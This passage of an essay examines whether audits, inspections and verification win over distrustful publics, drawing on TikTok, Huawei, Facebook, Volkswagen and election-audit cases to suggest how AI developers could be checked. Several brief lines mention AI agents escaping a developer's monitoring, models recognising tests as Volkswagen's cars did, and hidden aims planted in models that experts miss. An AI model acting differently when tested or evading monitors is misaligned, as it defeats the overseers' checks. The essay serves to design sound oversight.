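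The effect of openness on trust also varies by country. Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues (2013) ran similar experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea for *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government*. Transparency had weak and sometimes negative effects on trust in both countries, with stronger negative effects in South Korea. Experiments on American readers may therefore be a poor guide to how people elsewhere would react to a published audit.

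### Who delivers the news

People give more weight to a statement when the speaker seems to have nothing to gain from it. In *On increasing the persuasiveness of a low prestige communicator* (1966), Walster, Aronson and Abrahams had students read arguments from a convicted criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal had little influence when he argued for weaker law enforcement, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger law enforcement, which would have hurt people like him.

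Berinsky found the same pattern in politics. His *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2017) tested ways to correct the false rumor that President Obama's health reform would create "death panels" to decide whether sick people deserved care. The most effective correction came from a Republican politician, whose party opposed the reform, and it worked on readers of both parties.

A disliked messenger can have the opposite effect. Verasight asked respondents about the same proposal to transfer half of AI companies' stock to a public fund, but told a random subset that it came from Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent. Support among Republicans was 48% with his name and 59% without it. Assuming about 250 Republicans saw each version, the true difference could be anywhere from 2 to 20 points.

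A statement against the speaker's interest builds trust only if the audience recognizes it as one. Only 9% of Verasight's respondents thought that AI companies designed their regulatory proposals mainly to protect the public, and 43% thought that the proposals mainly benefited the companies, even though asking for regulation of one's own industry would seem to go against one's interest. Experts may regard an AI executive's warning about AI as an admission that hurts the company, while many other people hear an advertisement for a powerful product or an attempt to shut out competitors. Admitting a specific failure, as OpenAI did when it reported that its monitoring had missed what its agents were doing, is harder to interpret as advertising. A favorable finding would also be hard to dismiss if it came from a researcher who had publicly called the developer unsafe.

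### Whether distrustful people change their minds

Motivated reasoning is the tendency to scrutinize unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence. In the classic demonstration, *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper showed two studies with opposite conclusions to 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. Each side thought the study that supported its own view was better conducted, and reported holding that view more strongly afterwards. If the public treated AI audits this way, publishing more of them would deepen the disagreement.

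Later, larger experiments are more encouraging. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), Guess and Coppock randomly chose which participants would receive evidence on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. People on both sides generally shifted slightly toward the evidence, and the researchers found no sign that unwelcome evidence hardened their views.

Even strong suspicions can weaken when people see evidence that addresses them directly. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory to explain why. A language model then responded to each person's reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. A general certificate of good conduct would not address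 each doubter's reasons in this way. But a developer could hardly use its own model to defend its honesty, since doubters would suspect the model too.

Accepting a fact may also leave a person's opinion of the speaker unchanged. Nyhan, Porter and colleagues (2020), in *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, showed people corrections of false statements that Donald Trump had made during the 2016 campaign. The corrections made his supporters' factual beliefs more accurate but hardly affected how favorably they viewed him. Similarly, facts that support a distrusted developer's claims could fail to improve people's opinion of it. A skeptic might, without contradiction, accept that no large training run took place in December and still believe that the company would break its next promise.

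### An experiment on a skeptical public

None of these experiments showed people who distrusted a leading AI developer an audit of that developer, and none used a cryptographic proof. A study that did both would begin by asking participants how far they trust the company and the possible checkers, and would recruit mainly people with little trust. Everyone would then read the same claim, for instance that the model on sale is the one that evaluators tested. Random assignment would decide which evidence came with it:

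- no evidence beyond the company's statement
- the company's own test report
- an audit by a firm that the company chose and paid
- an audit by a firm that a third party chose and paid
- a cryptographic proof, explained in plain language
- the same proof, with a named critic of the company confirming that they had checked it

Half of each group would see sound evidence, and the other half would see evidence with a serious flaw, such as an audit that covered a different model. Participants would say how likely they think the claim is to be true, with a small payment for accuracy, and separately how much they trust the company. If a check raises belief in the claim equally in both halves, it produces the misplaced trust that O'Neill warns against.

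The researchers would need about 1,100 people for each version they compare, or roughly 13,000 for all twelve, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in belief from 20% to 25%. They would need about twice as many to compare how well two kinds of check help people tell sound evidence from flawed evidence. A study this large is expensive for a university but a small expense for a developer, although skeptics might reasonably object to a developer paying for it.

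If the researchers invented a company, they would avoid spreading false claims about a real one, but participants would have no history with it and so less reason to be suspicious. For audits, at least, the researchers could instead use real claims that have since been shown to be true or false, and tell participants the outcome at the end. They should also show some participants a hostile reply, such as a post pointing out that the auditor had received free tokens, because a real audit of a distrusted company would attract one within hours. A second survey a month later would show which beliefs had lasted.

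## Distrusted institutions that opened themselves to inspection

Nobody has run that experiment on AI, but companies and governments under suspicion have opened themselves to inspection. For four companies and the officials who run elections, there is enough evidence to compare what inspectors found with what people then believed.

### TikTok's Project Texas

American officials suspected that the Chinese government could use TikTok, a video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, to collect data on Americans or influence what they watched. TikTok responded with a $1.5 billion plan called Project Texas. *What Happened to TikTok's Project Texas?* (Perault, 2024) describes the plan based on a company briefing that Perault attended. A new American subsidiary would keep US users' data on servers run by Oracle, a US software company, which would also inspect the app's source code. Seven bodies,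 including the government committee that reviews foreign investments, would oversee parts of the plan.

The chair of the House committee responsible called the plan a "marketing scheme". Roll Call's *Obernolte, Johnson use tech backgrounds to question TikTok CEO* (2023) reports that Representative Jay Obernolte asked at a March 2023 hearing how TikTok would get the reviewed code into the live app. AdExchanger reported that TikTok's chief executive could not tell him whether outsiders could review both the app's code and the code on the servers. Without access to both, they might approve one program while users ran another.

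Perault complains that the critics seldom named a faulty feature or asked for a better one. His research center took money from TikTok, but he concedes that reports of the company spying on journalists gave people reason to distrust it.

In a letter to TikTok's new American owners, US senator Markey (2026) quotes a more basic objection from the Justice Department. Oracle had estimated that reviewing TikTok's roughly two billion lines of code would take three years. A department official said that even then, the review could not show that TikTok would use its features for "benign commercial ends". Code that promotes some videos over others looks the same whether its owner wants to sell advertising or spread propaganda.

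In 2024, before any reviewer had published a verdict on TikTok's code, Congress ordered ByteDance to sell the app's US business or see it banned. In January 2026, after President Trump had repeatedly delayed enforcement, ByteDance licensed its algorithm to a joint venture with mainly American owners. Source-code review is again one of the safeguards, and Oracle, which owns 15% of the venture, helps with it. Senator Markey's office says Oracle has refused repeated requests to explain its role. Markey also points out that ByteDance could hide a malicious change in an urgent security fix, forcing reviewers to choose between checking it thoroughly and protecting users quickly.

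The wider public was less alarmed than Congress. Pew Research Center found that support for a TikTok ban fell from 50% of American adults in March 2023 to 32% in the summer of 2024. Project Texas probably contributed little to the decline, since even legislators had hardly discussed its details.

### Huawei's source code in Banbury

British officials got much further with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone network equipment. In 2010 Huawei opened an evaluation center in Banbury, near Oxford, where security-cleared staff could examine its source code on behalf of the government and the phone companies. Huawei owned and funded the center. From 2014 an oversight board supervised it. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. The accounting firm Ernst & Young checked every year that the center could work independently of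 Huawei's headquarters.

According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019), the center, which had 38 staff, completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the phone companies. The board could offer only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks in the long term. The government's experts blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe that they resulted from interference by the Chinese state.

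The center also could not confirm that the source code it inspected matched the software installed in British networks. A compiler turns source code into a binary, the file that the equipment runs. To check that an installed binary came from the code in Banbury, the center had to compile that code itself and get an equivalent file. Huawei's way of building software made this very hard. Some of its tools could produce different results from the same input, the machines that did the compiling contained leftovers from earlier jobs, and components with the same version number differed significantly. The center tried with four products and concluded that it could not do this at any useful scale until Huawei rebuilt the whole process. Until then, nobody could rule out that the equipment contained code the inspectors had never seen.

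Two years later, the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* recorded that Huawei had supplied eight product builds whose code the center could link to the installed version. Huawei had also fixed all the vulnerabilities the center reported in 2020, but the overall quality of its software had not improved.

Both reports are unusually credible because every board member agreed to them, including the Huawei executive, and because the board published its full assessment with no confidential annex. A board that served Huawei's interests is unlikely to have written them. The reports also show that inspectors can learn a great deal about a company's competence without resolving the suspicion that led to the inspection.

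For a decade the officials closest to the inspections thought they could manage the risk. In January 2020 the government was still willing to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the 5G access network, which connects phones to masts, but it reversed that decision in July. The UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* attributes the reversal to US sanctions, which would force Huawei to replace American chip technology with parts that British experts could not vouch for. The years of inspection had not persuaded the US government, which had wanted Huawei out all along. Tarre (2026), in *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals*, reports that the removal is taking longer than expected. TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reports that the government has since disbanded the oversight board.

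### Facebook's favorable assessments

In 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Facebook of deceiving users about their privacy. Under the settlement, an independent assessor had to report on the company's privacy program every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired and paid the accounting firm PwC to do this, with the commission's approval. For the two years to February 2017, PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively enough to give reasonable assurance.

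During that period, Facebook learned that a researcher had passed user data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. His personality quiz had collected data in 2014 on up to 87 million people, most of them friends of the roughly 300,000 who had installed it. Facebook knew by December 2015, when *The Guardian* wrote about it, and asked the firm to delete the data. The redacted version of PwC's report that the public later obtained does not mention any of this. The full scale of the misuse emerged in March 2018, when a former Cambridge Analytica employee went to journalists.

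An assessor checks whether the company has the controls it describes and whether they operate as described. Facebook had a process for reviewing apps, so an assessor could truthfully report that the process existed. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion and changed the rules so that the assessor may no longer rely mainly on what management says and the commission can remove an assessor it is dissatisfied with.

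The favorable reports did not protect Facebook's reputation when the story broke. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, found that 79% of Facebook users it surveyed in 2017 believed the company was committed to protecting their privacy, compared with 28% in April 2018. By then, PwC's report mainly showed readers that such a report could be favorable even when something had gone badly wrong.

### Volkswagen on the road

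From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that passed the official emissions test, which was run in a laboratory, on rollers, following a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected these conditions, for instance when the wheels turned while the steering wheel stayed still. It switched the pollution controls fully on during the test and turned them down on the road.

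The people who exposed this did so by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, wanted evidence that diesels could run as cleanly in everyday use as American rules demanded. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who drove two Volkswagens and a BMW around California with portable instruments in the back. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and the other emitted 5 to 20 times. The BMW generally stayed within the limit.

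The engineers published their results in May 2014. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update that fixed little. California's regulator repeated the measurements, and in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its next year's models, Volkswagen admitted using software to cheat on emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software. The European Union has since added road tests to its approval process.

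Anyone with a car and the right instruments could check the university's figures, so nobody had to trust the university for long. The engineers could also work without Volkswagen's permission. They needed regulators to help explain the suspicious measurements, since high emissions alone do not prove that a company cheated.

### Persuading the side that lost

Elections are a harder test, since about half the voters may dislike the result and have a motive to doubt it. Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues (2017) write in *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* that an announced result should convince everyone, especially the losers. They assume that someone with a stake in the outcome will distrust any given voter, official or machine, so the election has to produce evidence that an observer can check.

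The oldest method is to let rival parties choose observers, who watch in person as election officials open the ballot boxes and count the votes. A losing voter may think the officials are corrupt, but she has less reason to think that of an observer her own party sent.

In 2021, Republican state senators in Arizona hired Cyber Ninjas, a firm whose head had spread claims that the 2020 presidential election was stolen, to recount by hand about 2.1 million ballots from the state's largest county. The firm found 99 more votes for Joe Biden and 261 fewer for Donald Trump than the official count. Election experts had criticized its methods, but Trump's supporters could hardly accuse it of favoring Biden. The firm also raised questions about thousands of ballots but had no means of answering them, and on that basis Trump still declared that the review had found fraud.

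### Counting a random sample

Election officials can check a machine count without recounting every ballot. In a risk-limiting audit, they draw paper ballots at random and read them by hand until the sample gives strong evidence that the announced winner really won. If it never does, they count every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop before a full count when the announced winner lost.

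Lindeman and Stark (2012) describe a version with a risk limit of 10%. Suppose a machine count gives one candidate 60% of the votes. The auditors allow for a small error and test a share of 59% against a tie. They keep a running number, T, which starts at 1. A ballot for the winner is 0.59 / 0.50 = 1.18 times as likely if the winner has 59% as it would be in a tie, so they multiply T by 1.18. A ballot for anyone else is 0.41 / 0.50 = 0.82 times as likely, so they multiply T by 0.82. T is therefore a likelihood ratio, built up one ballot at a time. The auditors stop when it passes 9.9, and order a full hand count if it falls below 0.011. In a sample that splits exactly 60 to 40, T grows like this:

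| Ballots drawn | For the announced winner | For others | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 7.3 |
| 120 | 72 | 48 | 10.9 |

The audit can end by the 120th ballot. If the vote had really been a tie, T would exceed 9.9 at most about one time in ten, and even less often if the announced winner had lost.

The number of ballots auditors need to read depends on the margin and barely depends on the size of the electorate. California counted 13.7 million ballots in the 2008 presidential election, and reading about 97 would have been enough to confirm Barack Obama's win with 61% of the vote. If he had won with 52%, auditors should have expected to read 3,860. In 2020 the margin in Georgia was so small that officials counted all 5 million or so presidential ballots by hand.

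Observers of an election audit must be able to see that the ballots are drawn fairly. When Merced County in California audited two local contests in 2011, each of the four people present contributed two digits to a starting number. A public formula turned that number into a list of 198 ballots out of 7,120, so no single person could have steered the choice. The auditors had already posted the computer's reading of every ballot online, where anyone could see that it did not change afterwards. All 198 ballots matched the posted readings.

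An audit of this kind will confirm a false result if somebody has added, removed or altered ballots, even if the auditors do their work correctly. Lindeman and Stark therefore warn that an audit without evidence about how officials kept the ballots "might be mere theater". Officials also need a complete list of the boxes and the number of ballots in each, or some ballots will have no chance of being selected.

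### The German ruling

Germany's highest court considered who must be able to check an election. In the 2005 federal election, 39 districts used voting computers, which recorded about two million votes according to the Library of Congress (2009). A federal institute had tested sample machines and approved the type. Two citizens challenged the election, arguing among other things that nobody had checked whether the machines in the polling stations matched the samples.

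The court ruled for them on a broader ground on March 3, 2009. *Use of voting computers in 2005 Bundestag election unconstitutional* (Federal Constitutional Court, 2009) requires that citizens be able to check the essential steps of an election reliably and "without any specialist knowledge". The machines stored votes only electronically, so neither voters nor election officials could see whether a vote had been recorded correctly. Official testing could not make up for that, however thorough it was.

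Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2009) held that publishing test reports or source code would add little to the public's ability to check voting machines, since only specialists can evaluate such material. The court also said that public checking lets honest officials refute unjustified suspicion. The interior ministry had argued that letting anyone verify every technical detail was too much to demand, but the court required less than that. It would accept a voting computer that also prints a paper record for the voter to inspect, because people could recount the paper. It let the 2005 election result stand because there was no sign that any machine had malfunctioned.

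Almost none of the checks available for AI would meet this standard. A citizen who receives a zero-knowledge proof has to trust a specialist that the mathematics is sound, just as a German voter had to trust the institute. The court was interpreting a constitutional rule about elections, and no such rule covers companies. But a skeptic who objects that they can't check a cryptographic proof themselves is making the same objection.

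### Whether audits change doubters' minds

In a national survey cited by Verified Voting (2025), a group that campaigns for risk-limiting audits, 61% of voters wanted these audits in their state after learning what they were, and 14% did not. Experiments also suggest that hearing about an audit raises confidence. *Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence* found that people shown a graphic about a real audit were more likely to be confident in that jurisdiction's elections than people shown a graphic about recycling. The effect did not extend to elections elsewhere.

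The result of an audit seems to matter less than who carries it out. In experiments with 2,000 Americans, Loffredo, Jaffe and colleagues found in *Trust in the Count* that how officials ran and announced an audit affected confidence more than the size of the error it uncovered. *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, an earlier version of the work by Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues, makes an exception for exceptionally large errors. The finding is encouraging for anyone designing an independent audit, but also somewhat worrying, because a dishonest institution could copy the reassuring features.

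Respondents in such experiments judge a description of an audit, which is different from accepting that their own candidate has just lost. MIT Election Lab (2023) concluded that researchers know little about how reforms and messages affect trust in real elections. The evidence from 2020 is discouraging. *Audits of the 2020 American election show an accurate vote count* (Baltz, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) bases its conclusion on audit results from around the country. Americans overall were more confident in the machinery of the 2020 election than in that of 2016, but the gap in confidence between the two parties had grown much wider (Stewart, 2022). According to Pew, 21% of Trump's voters thought the 2020 elections were run well, compared with 93% in 2024, when he won. Changes in voting methods were far too small to explain that increase.

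Audits may still have persuaded some doubters, and judges and officials who had to certify the results could rely on them. But a good audit did not win over most of the losing side while its leader kept saying the election was stolen.

### What AI developers could borrow

Critics could choose some of the inspectors. In the earlier example, a pass raised a skeptic's belief in the developer's good faith from 20% to only 31%, because the skeptic saw a 50% chance that the auditor was captured. If people the skeptic trusts had picked the auditor, and the skeptic put the chance of capture at 5%, the same pass would raise that belief to 62%. Unfavorable findings would count for less, however, if the inspector might fail any developer. Such an inspector would have to publish the evidence for a failure, though a pass would be convincing with little supporting evidence.

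A developer will worry that hostile inspectors will leak its secrets. It could let critics propose ten names and strike out a few, as parties to an arbitration often do. The remaining inspectors would have to keep technical details secret but would be free to publish their conclusions. The Arizona case suggests that both sides should also agree beforehand which questions the inspectors will answer and what would count as an answer. Otherwise, the inspectors can confirm the main point and still raise new suspicions.

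Random selection stops a company from steering inspectors toward its best work. Huawei's oversight board insisted that officials be free to choose which products to examine, after a contractual matter had limited their choice in practice. An AI developer could list its decisions to release models, including releases to its own staff, and have critics roll dice to pick which ones an auditor examines. The list has to be complete, as with ballots. If 10 of 100 decisions broke the company's rules, 20 random picks would include at least one of them about 90% of the time. Critics could also add a few picks of their own.

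Volkswagen's case is a strong argument for checks that outsiders can repeat without permission. Its software lowered the cars' emissions when it recognized the official test, and engineers caught this by measuring emissions on the road, where customers drive. Language models can sometimes recognize tests too, and outsiders can similarly test them through ordinary customer accounts.

The inspected product must also be the one in use. Obernolte questioned TikTok about this, the German complainants raised it in objecting to the voting computers, and it was the Banbury center's main technical problem. AI developers have an easier task here than Huawei did, because a model's weights are a file that needs no compiling, and the hashes and attestation described earlier can link that file to the running service.

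### A ballot is easy to read

These lessons from elections apply only partly to AI. Any literate person can read a marked ballot, and people from opposing parties will nearly always agree on whom it favors, but nobody can tell what a model aims at by looking at its weights. Experts with the best tools often miss a hidden aim that researchers planted, so an inspector chosen by critics might examine the weights in good faith and learn very little.

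A risk-limiting audit also has a full hand count to settle the result if the sample is unclear. A claim that a model is honest has no equivalent, because nobody can list every situation the model might meet. The four companies' cases fit this pattern. Nitrogen oxides have a legal limit and an instrument that measures them, and Volkswagen could not sustain its denials. TikTok's reviewers would have had to infer a purpose from code, and the Justice Department thought no review could do that.

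Election observers can watch a count without learning how anyone voted, but an inspector who reads an AI developer's training code learns its trade secrets. The losers of an election are also known and have parties to represent them. An AI developer's critics include people who think it is reckless and people who think its models are too restricted, and these groups might not accept each other's inspectors.

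Written conversations are the closest thing an AI developer has to ballots. If a developer says its model never recommends the company's own products unasked, volunteers from rival groups could read 300 randomly drawn conversations and mark each one as a breach or not. If they find none, anyone can calculate that a breach rate of 1% or more would produce that result less than 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). The users would have to consent or the developer would have to remove their details, and the volunteers would need to know that the sample was drawn from all conversations. They would be judging what the model wrote to those 300 people, which is a much narrower question than what the developer intended.
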